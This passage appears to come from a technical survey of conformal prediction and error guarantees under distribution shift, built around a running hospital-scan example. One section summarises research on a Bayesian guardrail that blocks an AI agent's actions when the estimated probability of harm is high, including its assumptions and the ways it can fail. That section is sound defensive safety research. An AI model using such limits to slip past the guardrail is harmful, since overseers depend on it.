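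If the hospital has kept the old definition, removing all these inclusions would not reduce coverage, and it would shrink the average set by at least 0.9 × 5% = 0.045 labels. A method that uses a single cutoff for "disease" adds more unnecessary labels, because it has to raise the cutoff from 0.6 to at least 0.9 and will then add the label to any healthy scan that scores in between.

In general, let m be the share of target cases whose label is in dispute, and μ the share that has the label under both definitions. The disputed cases make up a fraction θ = m/(m + μ) of the label under the wider definition. A method that is valid under both definitions must include the label on at least (θ − α)/θ of the disputed cases, and under the narrower definition its sets are larger than necessary by at least

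m(θ − α)/θ.

If θ is no more than α, this cost disappears, because the method could miss every disputed case and still meet its target.

This obstacle differs from the one behind the theorem that rules out coverage at every input. That theorem depends on inputs too rare to appear in the sample, so it loses its force when inputs repeat. The hospital's difficulty would remain even if there were only a handful of distinguishable scans and the developers knew the exact frequency of each. The lack of target labels also prevents anyone from working out accuracy from the inputs alone. Ben-David and colleagues proved related impossibility theorems for learning a classifier from unlabelled target data.

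If there are two possible definitions for labelling the target scans, the hospital's prediction sets need an extra fraction of a label per scan. If every labelling rule is possible, the sets may need to include nearly all the labels. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) proves that a method with valid average coverage must then return sets with an expected size of at least (1 − α)K of the K labels in the worst case, even if the distribution of target inputs is known.

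If the target labels are random, with all K equally likely whatever the input, a set of m labels contains the true one with probability m/K, so coverage of 1 − α requires an average of (1 − α)K labels. If the source data place no restriction on the target labels, the method must return equally large sets even when the true labels follow a simple rule, because it has no data that distinguish the two cases.

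Labels from earlier in the deployment don't protect against a later change. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) considers a method that learns each outcome before it predicts the next. The distribution of outcomes can change at some moment without any sign in the past data or the current input. If the method returns a bounded interval at that moment, the new outcome may lie outside it. So without a prior limit on how much the distribution can change, no method that always returns bounded intervals can keep its true miss rate below α with high probability at every moment.

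### Are the worst cases realistic?

These theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every possible target, but a classifier without such a guarantee may still work well at the next hospital.

Han and colleagues' experiments show how widely coverage can vary under shift. They calibrated ordinary conformal sets on source data, aiming for 90% coverage, and measured coverage after a shift. For models that recognise human actions from skeleton movements, coverage was 92% with new camera angles, 88% with new people, and 50% on a separate collection recorded with a different sensor. For a model calibrated on clip art and tested on photographs, coverage was 98% overall but only 19% for the worst-covered class of object.

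Giving each class its own cutoff raised coverage of the weakest class from 70% to 77% for the new people. With the different sensor, coverage of the weakest class stayed near zero. Han and colleagues note that which outcome would occur could not have been predicted from the source thresholds alone. The experiments show that large failures happen with ordinary data, though they don't prove the theorem.

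Practitioners might still object that the proofs rely on absurd targets, such as a hospital that receives the same misread scan forever, or patients chosen because the classifier gets them wrong. They would be right that a proof about all distributions gives little information about how often the bad ones occur.

*Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (Ruan, Dubois and Maddison, 2022) compares a learned representation, the features a model computes from an input before it makes a prediction, with a constant one, which discards the input. If the learned representation is chosen using source data alone, then under mild assumptions, for every target outside the range of the source data where it beats the constant one, there are many others where it does worse. This result counts targets without weighting them by how likely they are, so it doesn't show that a real hospital is likely to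 be a target where the learned representation does worse.

Excluding absurd targets is itself an assumption, and the guarantee then depends on it. Requiring targets to be "natural" doesn't specify which distributions are allowed. The hospital's even mix of machines is natural, and it was enough to break a 5% limit on the error rate. A revised definition of disease is natural too. A developer who rules out the worst cases has to specify which cases are still possible, because the size of the bound depends on them.

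Coverage at every input is possible under a precise assumption about the distribution. Vovk cites work that achieves it with informative prediction sets by assuming that the outcome is a linear function of the inputs plus normally distributed noise. Lei and Wasserman assume only that the distribution is reasonably smooth, and their sets approach coverage at every input as the sample grows. Both assumptions rule out the sudden jump at a single input that the proof of the impossibility theorem relies on, so neither result contradicts the theorem. If the assumption is false, the extra coverage may be lost.

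Han and colleagues recommend that practitioners first state how they assume the source and target are related, then check whether the available data determine the quantities the guarantee depends on, and collect target labels if the data do not.

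## Guarantees without target data when the possible shifts are limited

Developers who can't get a guarantee for every possible target can still get one for every target within a stated limit. They might assume that the mix of scans will change by no more than a set amount, or that no kind of scan will become more than five times as common, and then calculate the worst error rate the limit allows. The calculation is usually short, but the result depends heavily on the form of the limit. The same hospital can get a bound of 44% with one form and 11% with another.

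### A limit on total variation

The total variation distance (TV) between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. "The classifier errs" is an event, so

err_Q(f) ≤ err_P(f) + TV.

Once the calibration sample has fixed the cutoff, "the prediction set misses the true label" is an event too, and its probability is at most TV higher under Q than under P. Averaged over calibration samples, split conformal sets therefore satisfy

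coverage under Q ≥ 1 − α − TV.

For the two types of scan, TV is 0.4, because the share of type B rises from 10% to 50% and no other event's probability changes by more. The bound on target error is 3.8% + 40% = 43.8%, about four times the true 11%.

No one can lower this bound without knowing more about the shift. Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026), in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*, give a short proof that two distributions always differ by the full TV on the set of cases more likely under one than the other. At the hospital, that set is the type B scans. A classifier that misread every type B scan and no type A scan would have a source error of 10% and a target error of 50%, and the difference is exactly the TV. For the classifier in the example, the worst target has 40 percentage points less probability on the scans it reads correctly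 and 40 more on the scans it misreads.

To keep target coverage at 1 − α, developers can aim for source coverage of 1 − α + TV. For target coverage of 98% and a TV of 0.01, they would aim for 99% source coverage and use the 991st smallest of 1,000 scores instead of the 981st. This works only while TV is below α. When TV equals α, they need source coverage of 100%, which no finite sample can guarantee unless the sets contain every label.

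A cleverer method would not avoid this problem, as a diluted version of the single-case argument shows. Let t be the declared limit on TV.

1. Let Q produce a fixed pair (x, y) with probability t and otherwise draw a case from P. Its TV from P is at most t.
2. Coverage under Q is (1 − t) times source coverage, plus t times Pr[y ∈ Γ(x)].
3. Source coverage is at most 1. So coverage of 1 − α under Q requires Pr[y ∈ Γ(x)] ≥ 1 − α/t.

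For 98% coverage and t = 0.4, each label must be in the set at least 95% of the time, so at least 90% of sets contain both labels. A developer with a 98% target can get informative sets from a limit on total variation (TV) distance only if the share of type B stays below 12%.

### A limit on the density ratio

Developers can instead limit how much more common any case becomes. Let w be the density ratio, the probability of a case (x, y) under Q divided by its probability under P, and suppose w never exceeds Γ. Target error is source error with each misread case counted w times, so

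err_Q(f) = E_P[w · 1{f errs}] ≤ Γ · err_P(f).

At the hospital, type B scans are five times as common as in the source data and type A scans 5/9 as common. With Γ = 5, target error is at most 5 × 3.8% = 19%. The bound exceeds the true 11% because it counts all 38 calibration errors five times, although 18 of them are on type A scans, which have become rarer. With the correct ratio for each type, the total is

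(20 × 5 + 18 × 5/9) / 1,000 = 11%.

The same inequality holds for misses, so developers can keep target coverage at 1 − α by calibrating for a source miss rate of α/Γ. For 98% coverage and Γ = 5, the source miss rate is 0.4% and the threshold is the 997th smallest of 1,000 scores. Unlike a TV bound, any finite Γ allows informative sets if the calibration sample is large enough. Here 249 scans are enough.

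The disadvantage is that a finite Γ requires overlap. If 1% of the hospital's scans were of type C, TV would rise by at most one percentage point, but the density ratio would be infinite. The new definition of disease also makes the ratio infinite, because scans with minor findings never carry the label "disease" under P.

### Divergence balls

Several other measures average some function of the density ratio, so they allow a high ratio on rare cases. They are called f-divergences and have the form

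D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(w)],

where f is convex and f(1) = 0. The function ½|w − 1| gives total variation, w log w gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and (w − 1)² gives the χ² divergence. Cauchois and colleagues built conformal sets that are valid for every target within a divergence ρ of the source. Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, restate their correction and build on it.

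The correction depends on only two probabilities. Suppose a set has source coverage β and target coverage z. The divergence between P and Q is then at least

β f(z/β) + (1 − β) f((1 − z)/(1 − β)),

which is what remains of it if one records only whether each case is covered. The smallest z that keeps this expression at or below ρ is the worst possible target coverage. Developers raise β until that worst case reaches 1 − α. The same formula bounds error. For the χ² divergence, a source error of e can rise to at most e + √(ρe(1 − e)).

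The table compares the limits, each chosen to be just wide enough to include the hospital. The last column gives the smallest calibration sample for which the prediction sets can exclude at least one label at a 98% coverage target.

| Declared limit | Value that includes the hospital | Bound on target error | Scans needed for 98% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.4 | 43.8% | No number is enough |
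| KL divergence | 0.51 | 34.6% | About 17 trillion |
| χ² divergence | 1.78 | 29.3% | About 4,500 |
| Density ratio | 5 | 19% | 249 |
| Share of type B, with nothing else changing | 50% | 11% | 49 of each type |

All five bounds are correct, and none uses target data. They differ because each limit also allows targets other than the hospital, some of them much worse. For example, a KL limit of 0.51 allows an event with a source probability of one in 17 trillion to have a target probability of 2%.

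### Small changes to every scan

Suppose the hospital buys a scanner that adds slight noise to every image. Its images may never occur under P, so TV may be 1 and the density ratio infinite, even though a radiologist would see no difference. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) describes such shifts using a limit with two parameters, ε and ρ. P and Q are within the limit if source cases can be paired with target cases so that all but a fraction ρ of the pairs lie within distance ε. The paper proves that this is equivalent to moving every case by at most ε and then replacing a fraction ρ of them with anything. When ε = 0, the limit reduces to the total variation limit.

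If moving a case by ε changes its score by at most η, then at most a fraction ρ of target scores exceed their source partners' scores by more than η. Developers can therefore calibrate for source coverage of 1 − α + ρ and add η to the cutoff. With 99 scans, a coverage goal of 90%, ρ = 0.05 and η = 0.02, they would take the 95th smallest score and add 0.02. If that score is 0.80, the cutoff is 0.82, and the set contains every label to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 18%.

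ρ still has to be smaller than α, and η can be large. Image classifiers sometimes change their answer completely after a tiny, carefully chosen change to the pixels, and a worst-case η has to allow for that.

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares raising the level of the cutoff with adding to its value. Raising the level moves the cutoff to a higher calibration score, which may be much too high if there are few scores in that range. Adding a fixed amount can avoid this, but the amount needed for a guarantee depends on properties of the unknown distribution.

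### Calibration data from a drifting source

Calibration cases may come from different distributions. In a drifting population, for example, last month's scans resemble next month's more closely than last year's do. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give each calibration case i a fixed weight uᵢ between 0 and 1, and the new case a weight of 1. The cutoff is the smallest score such that cases scoring at or below it hold at least a share 1 − α of the total weight, with the new case's score treated as infinite. If every uᵢ is 1, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

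Let Z be the whole sequence of cases, and let Zⁱ be the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped. The theorem is that

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ uᵢ TV(Z, Zⁱ) / (1 + Σ uᵢ).

The proof swaps the new case with one picked at random in proportion to the weights. If no swap changed the distribution of the data, coverage would be at least 1 − α. When a swap does change it, coverage falls by at most the TV between the distributions before and after the swap, TV(Z, Zⁱ). If the cases are independent, this is at most twice the TV between the distributions of case i and the new case, because the swap changes two positions in the data.

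Suppose the share of type B rises steadily from 10% to 50% over the 1,000 calibration scans. With equal weights, the theorem allows coverage to fall up to 40 percentage points below the target. If each scan instead has 2% less weight than the one after it, the possible shortfall is only 3.9 points, so a 90% target guarantees at least 86% coverage. However, the 1,000 scans are then only about as informative as 100 equally weighted ones. With a 98% target, every prediction set would contain every label, because the new case has slightly more than 2% of the total weight, which makes the cutoff infinite. Barber and colleagues point out that if all the calibration weights are zero, the loss of coverage is zero but the prediction interval is the whole number line.

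On Australian electricity-use data, Barber and colleagues found that ordinary conformal intervals fell far below 90% coverage for a long stretch, while the weighted intervals stayed close to 90%. Weights can't help the hospital in the running example, because all 1,000 of its calibration scans are equally far from Q.

The theorem also holds with the scores in place of the full cases, which can make the bound much smaller. If the hospital started printing its logo in the corner of every scan, the TV between source and target scans would be 1. But if the classifier ignored the corner, the distribution of the scores would stay the same, so coverage wouldn't change.

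Even the TV distance between scores can mislead, because it ignores where they differ. Suppose the cutoff is 0.7 and a shift raises the scores of a tenth of cases from around 0.1 to around 0.3. TV is 0.1, but coverage stays the same. If the scores rise to around 0.9 instead, TV is still 0.1 and coverage falls by ten points. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, prefer the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far the scores move. But declaring a limit on that distance would give a weaker guarantee in this example. For source scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formula allows a coverage gap of 20 points in the first case and 40 in the second, while TV allows 10 in both.

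Xu and colleagues mainly use the distance as a quantity to reduce during training. They tested the method on six regression datasets, with targets that were unknown mixtures of the training distributions. The coverage gap fell to 3.2%, and the sets were on average 37% smaller than those of a worst-case method. They were smaller partly because the method accepts some loss of coverage, which the worst-case method is designed to prevent. The method also weights calibration cases by the density ratio of the inputs, so it needs target inputs.

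### Treating inputs and labels separately

A single limit on the whole shift has to be wide enough to cover the change in inputs, even when the developers know exactly what that change is. Ai and Ren therefore handle the input shift separately from the conditional shift, which is the change in the distribution of labels at a given input. To correct for the input shift, they weight each calibration case by the density ratio of its input. For the conditional shift, they assume that the distribution of labels at every input moves by at most ρ in some f-divergence, and they raise the level of the cutoff as Cauchois and colleagues do.

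Suppose the developers know that half the hospital's scans will be of type B, and that for any given scan the probability of disease will change by at most one percentage point. Target error is then at most 11% + 1% = 12%. A total variation limit covering the whole shift would have to be 0.41, which gives an upper bound of 44.8% on target error.

Raising the level requires a value for ρ but no target data. The weights require the density ratio, which the developers can calculate in advance if they know how the target inputs are selected. Otherwise they need unlabelled target inputs, and Ai and Ren estimate the ratio by training a classifier to distinguish these from source inputs. Any error in the estimate lowers the guaranteed coverage.

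Limiting the shift at every input is a strict assumption. The hospital's new definition affects only 5% of scans, but it changes their labels with certainty, so for those scans the total variation between the old and new label distributions is 1. To allow for this, ρ would have to be 1, which is too large to give a useful guarantee. The assumption suits a small change spread across all inputs, such as annotators making slightly more mistakes on every kind of scan.

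### Families of input shifts

The developers may know which features of the inputs could become more or less common without knowing by how much. Gibbs and colleagues guarantee coverage for every such shift at once. They start from the fact that coverage is 1 − α at every input exactly when

E_P[f(X) · (1{Y ∈ Γ(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0 for every function f.

No informative method can achieve this for every f, so the user picks a smaller family, such as all weighted sums of d chosen features. If f is non-negative, the equation means that coverage is 1 − α under the target distribution whose inputs have a density ratio proportional to f.

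The method replaces the single cutoff with a weighted sum of the features, so the cutoff depends on the input. It fits the weights by quantile regression, with a penalty of 1 − α for each unit by which a score exceeds the cutoff and α for each unit by which it falls short. At the minimum, misses and non-misses balance along every feature, as the equation requires. To make the guarantee hold in finite samples, Gibbs and colleagues repeat the regression for each new case.

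For the scans, two features, one for each type, give the same protection as calibrating each type separately. But features can overlap, so the developers could add features for age groups and sexes without calibrating every combination separately.

Larger families make the sets less informative. In the version of the method without random numbers, coverage in a group G lies between

1 − α and 1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) · Pr[X ∈ G]).

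With 1,000 scans, a 90% target and only the two types, coverage on type B is between 90% and 92%. With more than ten groups, the upper limit passes 100%, so the theorem no longer rules out sets that contain every label. A randomised version of the method has exactly 90% coverage in every group, however many groups there are. For families of shifts with infinitely many parameters, exact coverage is impossible, so the method estimates the coverage under each shift. In a simulation with two such shifts, the estimates matched the coverage that Gibbs and colleagues observed.

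*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) allows the features to depend on the label as well, so the family can include changes in how common a disease is. The method needs only one regression for all new cases. Its coverage error scales roughly as √(d/n), and a known lower bound shows that no method can improve on this rate for large samples. The guarantee needs a lot of data because it holds for the calibration sample actually drawn. The bound on the coverage error is proportional to the largest density ratio and includes a term for the confidence level. With 1,000 scans, a ratio of up to 5, a 90% target and 95% confidence, that term alone is 42 percentage points. With 100,000 scans it would be about 4.

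### Where the limit comes from

All these methods need someone to choose the limit, whether it is a number or a list of features. Long and colleagues state that estimation under shift "requires a known bound on their discrepancy", where "their" refers to the calibration and test distributions. Developers can't get this bound from the calibration data, which look the same whether the hospital's TV distance from the source is 0.01 or 0.4. A developer who wrongly declares 0.01 will therefore see no sign of the error in the calculation.

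Barber and colleagues argue that qualitative knowledge is often enough to choose weights in practice. For example, someone who expects gradual drift can give recent cases more weight without knowing how fast the drift is. This approach is reasonable, but it doesn't quantify the coverage.

The classifier's error at earlier buyers can provide a guarantee for the next one. Suppose the developers have measured the error at 19 hospitals, and the next hospital is exchangeable with them. The chance that its error is higher than at all 19 is then at most 5%, by the same rank argument as in conformal prediction. The assumption of a common distribution now applies to hospitals instead of scans. It fails if, for example, the developers start selling the classifier in another country.

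Developers can also start from an error limit and report how much shift it allows. If the source error is 3.8%, the error stays within a 5% limit under any shift with a TV of up to 0.012, or any density ratio up to 1.32. If only the mix of scans changes, the error stays within the limit as long as type B makes up no more than a sixth of them. A hospital manager may be able to judge whether type B is likely to exceed that share, and can check the actual share when the scans arrive.

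### Bounds on harm from a prior over hypotheses

Bayesian methods limit the shift in another way, by listing hypotheses about how the data arise. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to design a guardrail that blocks an AI system's action if the probability of harm is too high. The guardrail has a countable list of theories about the world, gives each a prior weight, and updates the weights as data arrive. Because the true probability of harm is unknown, the guardrail relies on the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

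The paper's first bound assumes i.i.d. data and holds only after some unspecified number of observations. The second drops the i.i.d. assumption. Each theory now describes the whole sequence of observations, so "half the scans will be of type B from June" can be part of a theory. The argument has three steps:

1. If the data follow the true theory, the reciprocal of that theory's posterior weight does not rise on average. The probability that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is therefore at most δ.
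2. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior weight never falls below δ times its prior weight.
3. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each one that has at least a fraction κ of the combined weight of itself and all those above it. If κ is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior weight, the true theory always stays on the list, and the highest probability of harm on the list is at least the true one.

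This bound holds at all times and for every action, however far future data are from past data. But it requires the true theory to have a positive prior weight, and the valid values of κ depend on that weight. If the weight is 1% and δ is 5%, κ must be below 0.0005, so the guardrail has to account for very unlikely theories.

The prior also can't settle a question that the data don't bear on. Suppose that under one theory the hospital keeps its definition of disease, under another it changes the definition next month, and the two theories make the same predictions until then. The ratio of their weights stays at its prior value, however many scans arrive before the change. If the second theory remains on the list, the guardrail must allow for all the harm it predicts. If the developers left it out and it is true, the guarantee fails. Bengio and colleagues describe the same difficulty with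 a theory about harm itself and one about harm as the system records it, which differ only once the recording fails.

A small simulation tested the guardrails. An agent repeatedly chose among ten actions with unknown average rewards, and an "explosion" ended the episode if a reward was too high. A hidden list of ten binary values determined the rewards, so there were 1,024 possible lists, or theories, with equal prior weight. For a 95% guarantee, κ would have to be below about 0.00005. Over 10,000 episodes, guardrails with κ near zero prevented most explosions but rejected almost every action, so the agent earned little. With κ near one, explosions were frequent. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging the theories' predictions, which comes with no such bound. For actions with a true harm probability of 50%, the estimate was usually too low when κ was large.

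The successor paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), makes the corresponding assumptions for a general-purpose predictor trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior. At least one correct causal model must be among the candidates, and every candidate must have a positive prior weight. The paper also requires that every future variable follow a causal mechanism that already governs some past variable. A new mix of scanners meets this requirement, but a new definition of disease meets it only if the mechanism behind the definition already operated in the past.

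Its main theorem bounds a different risk, the probability that training produces a predictor that would cause serious harm even behind a guardrail. This probability is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, multiplied by the factor by which training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities are small but don't calculate them. The theorem also measures danger by the Bayesian posterior, not the true distribution. If the training data contain too little information about a hazard, the posterior may underestimate it, a problem the paper leaves open.

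## Reweighting under covariate shift with unlabelled target inputs

If developers declare a limit on the shift in advance, that limit has to allow for many possible hospitals, most of them unlike the one that bought the classifier. Scans from that hospital, even without diagnoses, show which inputs have become more common and by how much. If the distribution of labels given inputs has not changed (the covariate shift assumption), the developers can weight each calibration case so that the source sample stands in for a sample from the hospital.

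### Target error with a known ratio

Let w(x) be the density ratio of the inputs, Q(x)/P(x). Under covariate shift it is also the ratio for whole cases, because Q(y | x) and P(y | x) are equal and cancel:

Q(x, y) / P(x, y) = Q(x) Q(y | x) / (P(x) P(y | x)) = w(x).

The developers can therefore estimate target error by adding up the weights of the misread calibration cases and dividing by n. With weights of 5/9 (0.556) for type A and 5 for type B, this gives the 11% already calculated for the hospital.

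The estimate is correct on average but noisier than the size of the calibration sample suggests, since a few heavily weighted cases decide most of it. A common rule of thumb for the loss is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ w(Xᵢ))² / Σ w(Xᵢ)².

With 900 scans of type A and 100 of type B, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (900 × 0.309 + 100 × 25), or 360. Even this is too high here, because the formula depends only on the weights, and in this example the errors are concentrated on the scans with the largest weights. The standard error of the weighted estimate is about 2.2 percentage points, while 360 labelled scans from the hospital itself would give about 1.6.

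The developers can get an exact confidence limit by rejection sampling, as *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* does. They keep each calibration case with probability w(x)/b, where b is the largest value of w. The cases they keep are independent draws from Q, so the ordinary binomial bound applies. With b = 5, they keep every type B scan and about one in nine type A scans, which leaves about 200 scans, and they should find about 22 errors. The 95% upper limit is then about 15%, which is a valid guarantee for the hospital, unlike the 4.95% limit from the unweighted count.

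### The weighted conformal quantile

Prediction sets need the same correction. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, gave each calibration score a share of the total weight instead of an equal vote. For a new input x, calibration case i has the share

pᵢ = w(Xᵢ) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)),

and the new case has the share that is left, w(x) divided by the same total. The cutoff is the same kind of weighted quantile as in Barber and colleagues' method for drifting data, the score at which the cases reach 1 − α of the total weight. If the new case's own share exceeds α, the set contains every label.

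Split conformal prediction rests on the fact that the new score is equally likely to have any rank. The weighted version replaces this with unequal probabilities:

1. Put all n + 1 cases in a pile and forget which one is new.
2. If case i is the new one, the probability density of the data is the product of P's density over the whole pile, times w(xᵢ), because the new case was the only draw from Q.
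3. The product over the pile is the same whichever case is new. So the probability that case i is the new one is w(xᵢ) divided by the sum of the weights in the pile.
4. The new score therefore takes each value in the pile with these probabilities, and it falls at or below their weighted 1 − α quantile with probability at least 1 − α.
5. That quantile involves the new score, which nobody knows. Replacing it with infinity changes the cutoff only when the new score is already above it, so the replacement doesn't affect whether the set covers the label.
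6. The result holds for every pile, and so on average.

Among 900 type A and 101 type B scans, each type B scan is nine times as likely as each type A scan to be the new one. Together, the type B scans have a 50% chance of including it, as they should.

Tibshirani and colleagues call data with this property weighted exchangeable. The joint density must be a product of one weight function per case and a factor that does not depend on the order of the cases. Independent draws from different distributions satisfy this if overlap holds, and so do some dependent data. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, so w needs to be known only up to a constant factor.

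In the earlier extreme case, every type B scan scores higher than every type A scan. With a coverage target of 98%, the unweighted cutoff leaves 19 of the 100 type B scores above it, and coverage at the hospital is about 90%. With weights, each type B scan has about 0.5% of the total weight, as does the new scan if it is type B, so the cutoff can leave only three type B scores above it. The sets then cover 96% of type B and all of type A, an average of 98%.

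Ordinary conformal coverage exceeds its target by at most 1/(n + 1), but weighted sets have no such limit without further conditions on the weights. Tibshirani and colleagues explain that one case with a large share of the total weight can move the cutoff a long way. With 1,000 calibration scans and a 98% target, the set contains every label for any input more than about 20 times as common under Q as under P.

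The ratio w can be simpler than the inputs. Images have thousands of dimensions, but if the hospital differs from the source only in its mix of machines, and each machine produces the same distribution of images everywhere, then w depends only on the machine. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a similar case in which one hospital has labelled data and another keeps a sensitive patient attribute private, reporting only how common it is, which is enough to compute the weights.

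### Scans with no counterpart in the source

Now suppose 10% of the hospital's scans are type C, and the rest are split evenly between A and B. The weights become 0.5 for type A and 4.5 for type B. For type C, the ratio is 10% divided by zero, and there are no calibration scans to weight.

Dividing the weighted error count by n gives (18 × 0.5 + 20 × 4.5) / 1,000 = 9.9%, which is the part of the hospital's error that comes from types A and B. Type C adds between 0 and 10 points, so target error is between 9.9% and 19.9%, and more source data won't narrow the range. If the developers divide by the sum of the weights instead of by n, which is common practice, they get 11%. That is the correct error rate for types A and B, but it is easy to mistake for the hospital's overall error rate.

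Prediction sets can keep their coverage without overlap, but some of them become uninformative. If the method returns both labels for every type C scan, it covers those scans with certainty and the rest at the target level. To do this, it must be able to identify type C scans. With real images, the boundary between inputs that are rare under P and inputs that are impossible under P is seldom clear, and estimated ratios make it less clear.

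### The airfoil experiment

Tibshirani and colleagues first demonstrated the weighted method on 1,503 NASA measurements of the noise made by airfoils, or wing sections, each with five features such as frequency and angle of attack. In each of 5,000 trials, they fitted a linear regression on a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter and tested on the remaining half. They then created a shift by resampling the test half, favouring low values of one feature and high values of another according to a known formula. The target coverage was 90%.

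Ordinary conformal intervals covered 90.2% of outcomes on average without a shift and 82.2% with one. Weighting by the true ratio raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%, but coverage varied more from trial to trial than it did without the weights. To find out why, Tibshirani and colleagues ran the ordinary method on unshifted data, with the calibration sample cut to the effective size of the weighted sample. Coverage varied by close to the same amount, so the smaller effective sample accounted for the extra variation.

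They also tried the method with an estimate of the ratio w, obtained, as in Ai and Ren's work, from a classifier that distinguishes target inputs from source inputs. If the classifier gives x a probability p(x) of coming from the target, then by Bayes' theorem the odds p(x)/(1 − p(x)) are proportional to w(x), which is enough because the method needs w only up to a constant factor. Average coverage was 91.0% with both logistic regression and random forests, although the random forests sometimes produced much longer intervals.

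This test was favourable because the data had only five features and the artificial shift followed exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. In about 2% of cases, the random forests gave a probability of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite. Tibshirani and colleagues therefore capped the probabilities at 0.99, which limits the odds to 99.

A cap like this can hide a lack of overlap. Suppose the developers compare 10,000 calibration scans with 10,000 hospital scans, and the classifier recognises type C perfectly. After capping, a type C scan has about 1% of the total weight. With a 98% coverage target, the scan still receives a prediction set that looks normal, but the cutoff for that set comes entirely from scans of types A and B.

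### Coverage for one calibration sample

The 98% guarantee for weighted sets is an average over calibration samples, and the developers have only one. Pournaderi and Xiang (2024), in *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, showed on four public datasets that weighting makes unusually low coverage more frequent, and proved the first bounds on how low it can go. If w is never above b, then with probability at least 1 − δ the miss rate of weighted split conformal sets is at most

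α + b √(2 ln(4/δ)/m) + 2C √(b/m),

where m is the number of calibration cases and C is a universal constant whose value is unknown. For the hospital, with b = 5, m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the middle term alone is 47 percentage points. The formula describes how the risk shrinks as the sample grows, but nobody can use it to certify a set.

*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) removed the unknown constant with a shorter argument. Let q be the score that a fraction 1 − α of target cases fall below. A cutoff that is too low lies below q, so the calibration scores below q must hold more than their expected share of the weight. Whether they do depends on one sum of independent terms at the fixed point q, so a single standard inequality bounds the probability. The developers can then raise the level of the weighted quantile until the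 probability that the cutoff is too low is at most δ.

With 1,000 scans and the hospital's weights, the crudest version of the bound requires raising the coverage target by 19 points, which is impossible from 90%. A sharper version requires 5.4 points, so the developers would run the method at 95.4% and could state with 95% confidence that at least 90% of their prediction sets at the hospital contain the true label. For 98% coverage, even the sharper version requires more than about 1,500 scans, and with fewer the method returns every label.

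The sharper bound depends on two averages of the ratio. One is the mean of w over target cases, which equals 1 plus the χ² divergence between Q and P. Dividing m by this mean gives the rule-of-thumb effective sample size, 360 in the example. Pournaderi proved that for any method with a single cutoff, some distribution of scores makes coverage miss its target by at least an amount set by this number, up to a constant factor.

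The other is the mean of w over the fraction α of target cases with the largest w. It matters because the missed cases may be the ones with large weights. For a large sample and a 90% target, the hospital's 1,000 scans count as 360 if misses are equally common on both types, but only about 210 if every miss is of type B.

When a subgroup is rare, the average ratio can be a better guide than the maximum. In Pournaderi's example, a group makes up 0.05% of the source and about 1% of the target, so its target-to-source ratio is about 21, and the ratio elsewhere is 0.99. Rejection sampling would discard about 95% of the calibration data because of this group. But the group is so small that it can account for at most a fifth of a 5% miss rate, and the average ratio over the 5% of target cases with the highest ratios is only 5.2. The developers could also cap the ratio at 1, which effectively ignores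 the group's growth. This lowers coverage by one point, which they can compute beforehand and add to the coverage target.

At the hospital, rejection sampling does better. Type B is half of the target, so the top 10% of cases all have the maximum ratio of 5, and averaging gains nothing. Rejection sampling keeps about 200 scans. For 90% coverage with 95% confidence, it can leave at most 12 of them uncovered, so the cutoff must cover 94% of them. It can also certify 98% coverage by using the highest of the 200 scores as the cutoff. But it discards data at random, so two analysts with the same scans would get different sets.

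### The ratio is unknown

All these guarantees assume that w is known. Practitioners have to estimate it from unlabelled inputs, and when the inputs are continuous, no finite sample is large enough to make the guarantees exact again.

*Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2022) proves a limit on methods that use a finite sample of labelled source cases and unlabelled target inputs. Suppose such a method achieves average coverage of 1 − α in the target whenever inputs and outcomes are continuous and the distribution of the outcome given the input is the same in both populations. Then, for every distribution that meets these conditions, almost every possible outcome y has probability at least 1 − α of being in the prediction set. If the outcome can be any real number, the expected length of the set is infinite.

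Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022), in *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift*, proved the corresponding result for guarantees with a failure probability δ. If the data include cases from both populations, the shift is a covariate shift, and overlap holds, then each possible outcome must be in the set with probability at least 1 − α − δ. They note that a similar result holds for discrete labels. With α = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, both "disease" and "no disease" would have to be in at least 93% of the sets.

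Both proofs use a link to a problem that looks unrelated, testing for conditional independence. Covariate shift means that once someone has seen the scan, knowing which population it came from adds nothing to what they know about its label. In other words, population and label are independent given the input. A valid prediction method would provide a test of this:

1. Collect data in which the target labels are known, hide them, run the method, and check one new target case. Report a dependence if its label lies outside the prediction set.
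2. If there is only covariate shift, the set misses the label with probability at most α. So the test gives a false alarm with probability at most α.
3. Shah and Peters proved in 2020 that for continuous data, any test with this false-alarm rate for every conditionally independent distribution is useless. Whatever dependence is present, the test reports it with probability at most α.
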